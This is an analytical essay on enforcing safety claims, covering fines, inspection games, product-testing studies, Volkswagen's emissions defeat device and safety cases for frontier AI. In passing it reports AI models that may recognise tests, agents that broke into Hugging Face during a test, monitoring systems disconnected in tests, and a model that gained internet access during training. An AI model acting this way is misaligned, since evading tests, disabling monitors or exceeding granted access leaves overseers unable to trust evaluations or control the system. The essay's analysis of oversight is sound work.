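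For high-risk systems, such as the program that ranks job applicants, the maximum fine for most breaches is also 3% or €15 million, although smaller companies face whichever figure is lower. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect information is 1% or €7.5 million, so a provider that misleads an inspector risks a smaller fine for the misleading answer than for the fault it hides.

American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Fortune (2026), SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the example above, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a €50 million delay even if detection were certain. Real deterrence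 would have to come from lost business or from a court counting many separate violations.

### Why a higher fine can mean fewer inspections

In the condition above, d is fixed, but inspectors choose how much to test, based partly on how much cheating they expect. If every supplier complies, testing wastes money, so the authority cuts back and cheating becomes profitable again. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Its usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other side's options equally good.

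The charger maker is indifferent between complying and cheating when d × €1 million equals €100,000, so d is 10%. Now suppose a test costs the authority €4,000 and reveals 80% of faults, and catching a cheat is worth €25,000 to it. If v is the share of suppliers that cheat, the authority is indifferent about testing when

v × 0.8 × €25,000 = €4,000

This makes v 20%. If legislators double the total penalty to €2 million, d falls to 5%, because half as much inspection now keeps the supplier indifferent between cheating and complying. But v stays at 20%, because the penalty doesn't enter the authority's calculation. Either halving the cost of a test or doubling the value the authority places on catching a cheat would cut cheating to 10%.

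This result weakens the case for using larger fines to prevent false declarations, but it holds only if the authority is free to adjust its testing. If the law fixes the share of products it must test each year, a higher fine deters cheating. A higher fine also helps if the authority keeps the money, since catching a cheat is then worth more to it. Fixed testing rates are hard to defend politically, though, because a programme that deters well finds few faults and can look like a waste of money.

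Real authorities don't know v, so they are unlikely to settle at exactly these figures. Still, the game suggests that cheap, repeatable tests of AI models could reduce false claims more than a higher maximum fine would.

### Mistakes, unknown risks and unpaid fines

Many suppliers break the rules without deciding to. In January 2010 Haier, an appliance maker, settled with the US Department of Energy over four freezer models that may have used more electricity than declared because of a defective part. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the case. A fine can still encourage a company like Haier to check its parts more carefully. In that case the fine improves quality control rather than honesty, and it helps only if the extra checks would have found the fault.

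An AI developer may also release a model with a dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for. The threat of a fine can't make the developer disclose something it doesn't know. If the penalty depends on what the developer knew, the threat can even discourage testing, because a developer that tests less is less likely to be fined. Legislators can reduce this problem by penalising a failure to test as well as a false result.

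Weak enforcement is probably the most common failure. According to the EU's guidance, authorities usually ask for a voluntary correction before they order anything. If a first offence only requires the supplier to make the correction it should have made anyway, it loses little by waiting until someone finds the fault. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so raising the maximum fine does little to deter a start-up close to bankruptcy.

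### How often declared products fail

The most widely quoted figures come from the TIC Council, which represents companies that sell testing, inspection and certification. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) describes the council's 2022 study. Researchers picked 120 electrical products, including well-known and unbranded goods, at random from shops in seven EU countries. All carried a CE mark based on the manufacturer's own assessment, with no sign of third-party involvement. A laboratory with no ties to the TIC Council tested them against safety clauses such as those on overheating and double insulation. It found that 85 (71%) failed and 28 (23%) had dangerous faults.

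The TIC Council's members would gain customers if the EU required more third-party testing. So would Nemko and so would Intertek (2023), which concluded that the EU market was "still full of" non-compliant self-declared products. Using an independent laboratory makes the study's test results more credible, but the study included no certified products, so it can't show that certified ones would have done better.

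BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that the share of dangerous products had risen from 17% in the TIC Council's first study, in 2012. The later study covered only 120 products, so a rise of six percentage points could easily be chance.

Britain's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has no testing services to promote. For OPSS's *Product Safety* (2023), buyers chose popular products in 14 categories between October 2021 and March 2022, half online and half in shops. Laboratories tested 700, and 360 complied with every requirement tested. Of the 340 that failed, 81 (12% of those tested) had faults that could cause harm. Most of the other failures involved defects such as a missing address or warning. For example, eight of 50 items of children's nightwear failed because of missing labels or fire warnings, but all 50 met the flammability requirements.

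Button batteries did much worse. All 50 lacked required warnings or information, and 43 failed a test of child-resistant packaging. A swallowed battery can kill a child. But the requirements came from a published specification for batteries, so a failure didn't necessarily mean the supplier had signed a false declaration.

Full compliance was slightly more common among products bought in shops (191 of 350) than among those bought online (169). Potentially harmful faults were about equally common, with 39 in shops and 42 online. OPSS warns against using these figures as national rates because the buyers deliberately chose popular products.

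Other studies found even higher failure rates in narrower samples. OPSS cites electrical safety tests by the consumer group Which? that about three-quarters of 35 little-known chargers, travel adapters and power banks failed. LightingEurope (2025), a lighting trade body, had 15 children's night lights and LED strips tested, and all failed. Its members compete with cheap imports, and it had deliberately looked for failures in two product groups bought online.

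Public authorities tested 173 electronic products for hazardous substances and checked their markings, and 91 failed, according to Mediaconnect's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*.

| Study | Tested | Failed any requirement | Serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIC Council, 2022 | 120 | 71% | 23% dangerous |
| OPSS, 2021–22 | 700 | 49% | 12% potentially harmful |
| LightingEurope, 2024 | 15 | 100% | Not separated |
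| EU authorities (Mediaconnect) | 173 | 53% | Not separated |

In the earlier examples, a buyer was 80% confident in a declaration before any checks. For the popular goods in the OPSS sample, the right starting confidence would have been about 51% that a product complied fully, but 88% that it had no potentially harmful faults. A study of AI safety claims would also need to measure these separately, or it would count a late report the same as a dangerous model.

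### Certified products also fail

Australian and New Zealand regulators have published the kind of data that the TIC Council's study lacks. Under their Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS), suppliers declare that their household electrical goods are safe. Goods in the riskiest class, Level 3, also need a certificate before sale, which EESS's *Certificate of Conformity* describes as the result of an independent review of the evidence.

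In 2022–23 the regulators bought 93 models from shops, wholesalers and websites, all in Level 3, which requires certification, and sent them to accredited laboratories. EESS's *Check Testing Report 2022-2023* (2026) records that 57 passed and 36 (39%) failed. None had a fault in the most severe class. All ten refrigerators passed, but all ten pool chlorinators failed on their markings, and some also had more serious faults. Seven of ten night lights had problems with how securely their casings closed.

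The 39% figure shows that a certificate for a product type is not enough to make later units comply, but it isn't a fair estimate for certified goods in general. The regulators used incident reports, recalls and past results to choose products that were likely to fail or dangerous if they did, and then tested the most troublesome clauses.

Some suppliers avoid certification. Of 22 LED lamps in the 2019–20 tests, 11 failed, and Atkins (2022) notes that seven of those 11 weren't registered. Since suppliers need a certificate before they can register a Level 3 product, these seven had apparently bypassed certification. Stricter certification wouldn't have stopped their sale, but an inspector with money to buy products could find them.

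The 2020–21 programme covered all three risk levels and found the most severe class of fault in three of 142 models, according to EESS (2025). All three were extension cords with poorly attached conductors, and their suppliers recalled them. Some of the 30 battery chargers tested that year failed tests for overheating or fire resistance.

Testing was hard to sustain the next year, when Covid-19, a shortage of laboratory capacity and floods cut the programme to 15 models (EESS, 2025). Some isolator switches failed serious tests for water and heat resistance, then passed when laboratories repeated the tests. The regulators suspected faults in either production or testing. A supplier facing a large fine would have good reason to demand such a retest.

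Australia's energy regulator gets much better results. It tested 64 appliance models in 2022–23, and 62 met the requirements (GEMS Regulator, *GEMS Compliance*, 2025). Of the other two, one was a television that failed and lost its registration, and one was a water heater registered only in New Zealand. Of the 61 models tested a year earlier, 53 had passed by the time the regulator published *GEMS Compliance* (2023). The two Australian programmes test different things, so the gap is weak evidence of which one deters better. An energy test mostly compares a few measurements with a limit, while a night light can fail in many ways.

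Two features of the energy programme probably strengthen deterrence. The regulator publishes the brand and model of everything it tests, so buyers can avoid products that fail. The electrical safety reports give only totals by product type. The energy regulator also searches for other models that rely on the same test report or have the same specifications. After one refrigerator failed, two models sold under other brands lost their registrations too. These searches extend coverage without more testing, and they would suit AI well, since hundreds of products can share one underlying model.

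### Energy Star after the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is the US government's label for efficient appliances, and until 2011 most manufacturers could obtain it by declaring their own results. To test the system, GAO invented four companies and submitted 20 imaginary products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and hadn't answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials admitted that probably nobody had read its description, because its energy figures had passed an automated plausibility check. Another approved product was an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor took 30 minutes to approve.

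Only four of the 20 products required independent verification. Energy Star rejected a fan after asking the designated testing body, which had never tested it, and rejected a light bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. But it approved the air cleaner after GAO confirmed by email that the product met the required safety standard. It did not respond to the fourth application, for a string of lights. Outside verification therefore worked when officials contacted the third party, but asking about a third party on a form was not enough.

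GAO didn't test the checks on products already on sale. Officials said these checks included annual tests, which covered only high-volume products, and complaints from competitors. Such complaints had led to a dispute over LG refrigerators. The application forms also warned that false statements were a crime, but cited the wrong title of the US Code.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then required third-party certification before a product could carry the label, and further tests on products already on the market. AHAM, the appliance makers' trade association, says the verification requirement took effect on 1 January 2011. Manufacturers can still use their own laboratories under supervision, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

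ENERGY STAR required testing of at least 10% of certified basic models each year, according to an archived page from 2012. If the tests catch nearly every shortfall, about 10% of the models that fall short would be caught each year. According to ENERGY STAR, the agency may nominate up to half of the products and the certification bodies choose the rest at random, which is a sensible mix of targeted and random sampling.

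In 2023, certification bodies tested 1,218 models and the EPA disqualified 74. EPA's *ENERGY STAR® Labeled Products* (2024) reports this as a 94% compliance rate. Lighting accounted for 45 of the disqualifications but only 132 of the tests, although some of the disqualified lighting models had failed in an earlier year. The EPA now monitors bulb makers with poor records more closely.

It is unclear how much of the 94% is due to certification, because GAO used imaginary products and so did not measure how many real ones complied in 2010. Certification and wider testing were also introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated. GAO's exercise is better evidence about the approval process than about compliance. An inspector could run a similar exercise for AI by submitting a safety report with deliberate errors to an assessor and seeing whether anyone noticed.

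### Self-certified cars and workplace equipment

American carmakers have certified their own vehicles since the late 1960s, and new models don't need government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some new cars from dealers and has them tested against selected federal safety standards. If a model doesn't comply, the manufacturer normally has to recall it and repair every car free of charge.

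The cost of a recall can deter cheating even at a low intensity. If a company has sold 200,000 cars and each repair costs $300, a recall costs $60 million. At an intensity of 5%, the expected loss is $3 million, which outweighs a $2 million saving on a cheaper part. The penalty also grows with the number of people exposed.

AI developers face a weaker version of this threat. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace every copy in an afternoon. Correction is therefore far easier than it is for cars, but getting caught also costs the company much less.

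The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires approved laboratories to certify certain electrical products used in workplaces. By OSHA's account, the European Commission asked it to accept suppliers' declarations instead, arguing that they assured safety and that the American system was a barrier to trade. In *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), OSHA announced that it would not start the process of changing its rules.

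OSHA weighed the quality of surveillance under each system, the cost of running a declaration system and the effects on trade. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Will Not Adopt EU's SDoC System* (2010), the main difficulty is that declarations require governments to check products already on the market, while certification happens before sale. OSHA usually enforces its rules against employers, so it would also have needed a new way to pursue manufacturers. The car regulator already had the power to order recalls and a budget for buying cars. This difference in powers and budget probably explains the two policies better than any difference between cars and power tools.

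### How three cars exposed Volkswagen

In the United States, the EPA issued an emissions certificate for each type of car engine, but relied largely on the manufacturers' own measurements. Cars were tested on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, ran the pollution controls fully while it lasted, and cut them back on the road.

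Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a laboratory. The researchers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 after regulators pressed it for an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

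In the formula for d, the standard test's sensitivity to this fault was close to zero. Testing every Volkswagen on rollers would have given complete coverage and still found nothing. Testing three cars on the road was enough to find the fault because it was large, affected every trip and came from software that all cars of the type shared.

Volkswagen's penalties also show the limits of large fines. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, on top of earlier settlements with car owners and regulators. The law had provided for heavy penalties all along, but they do little to deter a company that believes nobody will test its cars on the road.

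An AI model that detects when it is being tested could cause the same problem even if no programmer was dishonest. Adding more familiar test questions wouldn't reveal it, so inspectors would need to test the model under conditions of ordinary use, as they would test a car on the road.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect of intensity

None of these product studies measured how much more suppliers comply when authorities test more. To find out, an authority would have to randomly assign suppliers different chances of inspection, tell them those chances, and later compare their compliance using the same random tests for everyone.

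Australia accidentally came close to testing whether suppliers become careless when checks drop sharply. The number of models tested in its electrical safety programme fell from 142 to 15 and then rose to 93. But the regulators changed the product types each year and chose likely offenders, so the pass rates can't show whether suppliers became less careful.

Workplace inspections offer better evidence, although not about declarations. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state randomly chose to inspect with similar ones it didn't choose. Injuries fell by about 9% at the inspected workplaces. The comparison measured the effect of an actual visit, but it couldn't isolate the effect on companies that only fear a visit, which deterrence also requires. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how closely others checked their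 reports, but it also changed the auditors' pay and selection, so it can't isolate the effect of checking.

The case for more intensive surveillance therefore rests on a plausible theory and on evidence that inspections can change behaviour. Nobody yet knows how much more honest declarations would become if an authority raised d from 4% to 10%.

### Penalties for AI developers so far

No regulator is known to have fined the developer of a leading AI model for a false safety claim about that model, though regulators have penalised AI companies over other matters. The US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" after finding that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 over its use of personal data, and OpenAI contested the fine.

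US state officials have become more active. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a letter to OpenAI of 4 August, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general claimed that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection laws. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs, such as tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and seeks to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable too. The letter and the lawsuit both create costs, but neither establishes that OpenAI broke the law.

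OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that stricter rules might both help prevent a catastrophe and hinder OpenAI's competitors.

The clearest allegation of a broken safety promise came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. Its published safety framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

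OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. Fortune (2026) reported the company's view that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report. Neither a court nor California's attorney general is known to have ruled on the allegation.

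The Midas Project's reading is that a missing safeguard is enough to prove a breach. OpenAI's reading also requires proof that the model could act autonomously for long periods, and OpenAI itself assesses whether a model meets that threshold. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along. But if a company can decide what a promise means in the same report that announces the model, an outsider has little chance of proving a breach, however closely it watches.

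An inspector can't measure a charger against a standard whose limits are unclear, or check an AI developer against a framework whose conditions are unclear. California could require developers to define those conditions before a release. Its courts could also interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. That would give developers a reason to write promises that outsiders can check.

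## Safety cases written by the developer

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on an unclear condition in OpenAI's safety framework. A safety case is supposed to prevent such disputes, because its author has to spell out every step from the evidence to the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the usual definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

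Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to offshore oil, military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for advanced AI models, as a form of self-regulation and as something governments could require.

A declaration for a phone charger states that the charger meets the standard. A test report gives results, such as the voltage at which the insulation broke down. A risk assessment lists what could go wrong, such as a shock or a fire, and estimates how likely and how severe each would be. A safety case uses both to explain why the test results, given those hazards, justify the declaration's conclusion. A reader who rejects the conclusion can then point to the step in the reasoning that fails.

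### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat assistant and claims that it does not give novices material help with making a dangerous biological agent. Leading developers can no longer count on the simplest argument for such a claim, that the model lacks the necessary knowledge (an "inability argument"). Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. This developer therefore relies on its safeguards.

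| Part of the case | In the example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Novices who use the assistant get no material help with making a dangerous biological agent |
| Context | The developer's own app with its filters on; a novice has no laboratory training; "material help" means more progress on a harmless stand-in task than a search engine allows |
| Sub-claim A, with evidence | The assistant almost never gives a useful answer to a direct request: it gave none to 3,000 test requests |
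| Sub-claim B, with evidence | Novices can't get round the safeguards: 60 novices tried for a week each, and none succeeded |
| Sub-claim C, with evidence | If someone publishes a way round the safeguards, the developer blocks it before a novice can finish the task: in a drill, staff needed two days |
| Assumptions | The test requests resemble real ones; the 60 novices tried as hard as a real attacker would; customers get the version that the developer tested |
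| Defeater | A user could split the task into questions that each look harmless |

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines a defeater as a doubt or objection that challenges a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The developer could investigate this defeater by paying people to try splitting up the task. If they succeed, the developer has to improve the filter or weaken the claim.

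The case also needs a side-claim, a reason to think that A, B and C together are enough to support the top claim. This side-claim deserves the closest scrutiny. The context includes only the developer's own app, so the case does not cover a business that uses the model through the API and sets its own filters.

Laying the argument out also shows that some of its evidence is much weaker than the rest. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without a useful answer rule out, with about 95% confidence, a rate of useful answers above one in 1,000. A trial in which none of 60 novices succeeded rules out only success rates above one in 20, so if 1,000 novices seriously tried, 50 could succeed without contradicting the trial.

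### How confidence passes through the argument

Suppose the developer is 90% confident in each of the three sub-claims. The top claim needs all three, so if the doubts about them are independent, confidence in the top claim is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

In practice the doubts are unlikely to be independent. For example, the same two biologists may have decided what counted as a useful answer in the test requests, the novice trial and the drill. If the only doubt about each sub-claim is whether those biologists were right, the three sub-claims are either all true or all false, and confidence in the top claim is 90%. If no two sub-claims can be false together, it is 70%. Confidence of 90% in each sub-claim is therefore compatible with any figure from 70% to 90% for the top claim.

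The shared assumption weakens the case more if the developer did not account for it. Suppose the developer reached each 90% figure by assuming the biologists' judgment was correct, but should have been only 80% confident in that judgment. If the case fails whenever the biologists are wrong, the developer's confidence in the case should be 0.8 × 0.73, or about 58%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied this arithmetic to part of a safety case about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They used Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which offers two ways to combine probabilities. The product method multiplies them, as above. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts and subtracts the total from one, which gives the 70% in the example. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum-of-doubts figure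 is a valid minimum even if the doubts aren't independent.

Their fragment had three links from evidence to a claim and four side-claims. For illustration, they gave the three links probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. Including the side-claims reduced the result to about 20%, and adding up the doubts about each component gave a minimum of zero. For the fragment to reach 95%, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such a figure for claims such as how quickly a company will notice a new type of attack. Reaching 95% for the full case would be even harder, since the fragment is only a small part of it.

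Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If the developer had two independent arguments, each sufficient alone and 73% likely to be sound, confidence would rise to about 93%. A shared assumption would reduce this gain, because the two arguments would be more likely to fail together.

### How developers could state their confidence

A safety case can include both a probability of harm and a level of confidence in that claim. For example, a developer might claim that the chance of a major cyberattack is below 1%, and be 70% or 95% confident that its argument supports this claim. Developers can trade the strength of a claim against their confidence in it, since a modest claim is easier to support than "no risk". Readers need both figures because high confidence may only mean that the claim was weak.

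The harder problem is where the figures come from. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with language models, so that an outsider can repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. This would make the estimates more transparent, but the models may share mistakes, and repeating the exercise would then reproduce them.

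Another approach is to count defeaters, or doubts about the safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 6|8 means that the case's author has resolved six of eight known doubts. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A developer can also inflate the score by listing trivial doubts. If it adds twelve and resolves them all, 6|8 becomes 18|20, even though two serious doubts remain unresolved.

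*Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes estimating a probability the last step. The safety case's author first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, and records what happened to each. If nobody can resolve a doubt, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Someone must openly assess and accept any doubts that remain at the end. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the method, concede that reliable absolute probabilities may often be unattainable.

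Other industries partly avoid the problem with standards. A carmaker can follow ISO 26262, which sets how rigorous the safety work must be for each level of risk. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI in 2025, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough. Until there is one, the most useful product of these methods is probably the list of weakest steps, because the developer can use it to decide what to test next.

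### Why the developer should write it, and why not

The developer knows things that nobody else can easily learn, because it chose the training data, ran the failed experiments and heard its own engineers' complaints. Feakins and colleagues argue that a system's safety comes mostly from this development history. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An outsider can test a finished model but may never learn which problems the developer noticed and tolerated.

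Having the developer write the safety case also fits its responsibility for the release. In safety engineering, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains after precautions. If the developer, which profits from the release, had to sign an argument written by someone else, it could later blame that argument if the release caused harm.

But a developer that writes its own safety case also chooses what to claim. In the worked example, the developer decided what "material help" means, and could have chosen a definition under which its model was sure to pass. A developer can also leave out a trial with an unfavorable result without stating anything false. It may want to believe the conclusion, and so look less hard for evidence against it.

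Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for such biases, which includes checking whether a stand-in task is unusually difficult. If no novice could finish the task with any amount of help, the 60 failures would be almost useless as evidence, but a developer pleased with the result has little reason to check. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also bring in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case.

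### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known safety case to fail, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, had an expert author and an independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official review of the accident, which reported in 2009.

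The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find this sort of hazard. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

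The people involved treated the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway". But British Aerospace, a predecessor of BAE Systems, had added an air-conditioning system in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling modification in about 1989, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The review listed both changes among the causes of the accident. Part of the 30-year record predated these changes, so it was not evidence that the modified aircraft was safe.

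BAE missed the danger in its safety case, even though its better access put it in a good position to understand changes that its own predecessor had made. It was also reviewing its own firm's past work, which is when confirmation bias should be strongest.

The ministry accepted BAE's safety case for the Nimrod with little challenge. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Nimrod review's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, "did not ask some intelligent questions". The review gave BAE "substantial responsibility" for the failure and QinetiQ a share, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. One example can't show whether a different author would have written a better safety case, but it does show that appointing an independent adviser doesn't ensure that anyone challenges the case.

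The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to a Military Aviation Authority presentation (UK MAA, 2014). One of the four it rejected would have renamed safety cases "risk cases" to focus their writers' attention on what could go wrong.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method itself is a problem, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to start from the hazards instead and look for ways the system could cause them. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

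Advocates reply that the Nimrod case was "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made, and that a proper safety case develops from hazard analysis throughout a system's life. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply, in much the same way, that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk. Assurance 2.0 comes closer to Leveson's position by making the search for objections part of the method.

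The replies answer her point about bias better than her point about evidence. If every failed safety case counts as a bad one, no accident could ever count against the method. Feakins and colleagues show that dangerous industries use safety cases widely, but not that safety cases reduced accidents. Recording defeaters still seems a real improvement because written objections are harder to ignore, though it depends on someone wanting to find them.

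### What AI developers do so far

The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published templates for developers to adapt. Barrett and colleagues based their calculations on the template for cyberattacks, whose top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The supporting claims are that the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

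Feakins and colleagues criticise much of this work for focusing on the release decision. A case that begins with a finished model can include test results that found nothing bad, but it leaves out whether the developer could have removed dangerous material from the training data. They also object to a separate case for each stage of development, because a choice in training can create a problem that appears only in use.

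Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks refer to safety cases. But developers mostly publish system cards and, in Anthropic's case, Risk Reports. A system card usually gives both test results and the developer's judgment, but readers often have to reconstruct the argument connecting them.

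OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a statement of 28 September 2026. It published the statement after one of its models had gained limited internet access during training and the company had paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

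IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the accompanying guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run, and the managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines cover only training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and not the decision to release a model, which is the subject of most published work on AI safety cases.

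In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it lists precautions. A developer could take every precaution on a list and still have no argument that they are enough, which is what the side-claim in the worked example states. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model.

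OpenAI resumed the paused training on 1 October, three days after the statement, after tightening its security. The outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the vulnerabilities they had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI is not known to have published any of these cases, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain defeaters or only a list of precautions.

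### Tying the case to what happens after release

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings as they are when the developer finishes writing it. To keep the case current, the developer can give each assumption an indicator to monitor, a limit, and an action that a named person must take when the indicator passes the limit. The assistant in the example might have the following indicators, limits and actions.

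| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards still block direct requests | Useful answers to 3,000 requests that staff send each month from ordinary accounts | Four or more | The head of safety blocks the whole topic within a day |
| Novices have no working way round the safeguards | Methods that researchers report or staff find in public forums | One that staff can reproduce | The filter team blocks it within two days, or the head of safety blocks the topic |
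| Staff can block a new method quickly | Time from first report to working block | More than two days | The head of product restricts the assistant to registered users until a drill succeeds |
| Customers get the version that the developer tested | Changes to the model, filters or system prompt | Any change | The testing team repeats the tests before the change reaches most users |

The limit of four in the top row is a compromise. If the assistant's true rate of useful answers is one in 3,000, well within the claim, staff will see four or more in only about 2% of months. If a software update raises the rate to one in 500, they have an 85% chance of noticing in the first month. A limit of one would catch the change almost every time, but would also raise an alarm in 63% of the months when nothing was wrong, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

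Suppose staff count six useful answers in June. The head of safety blocks the topic, which annoys biology students who use the assistant. Sub-claim A and the top claim are now unsupported until the developer has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the tests. The company should agree on this response before release because blocking the topic costs it money, and in June, with customers complaining, it would be tempted to decide that six was within the normal range.

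The Nimrod safety case had no such rule. In November 2004, while it was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The review said this should have been a "wake up call". If the safety case had stated the assumption that the ducts were sound, set a limit of one rupture, and made an officer responsible for acting on it, somebody would have had to re-examine the hot pipes almost two years before the fire.

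The scheme can't cover an assumption that nobody wrote down. Barrett and colleagues met this problem in the cyber template, which relies on monitoring after release to catch new kinds of attack because nobody can test for them beforehand. But the developer can't be sure that its monitoring will recognise something it has never seen. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit the damage from a surprise.

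No developer is known to publish a safety case in which every assumption has an indicator, a limit and an action. The cyber template comes close, since it requires the developer to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, but it is a non-binding proposal by researchers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers tell the AI Office which conditions would undermine their reasoning. OpenAI must revise its reports to the Office if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These conditions serve as indicators, but the action they require is only a revised report.

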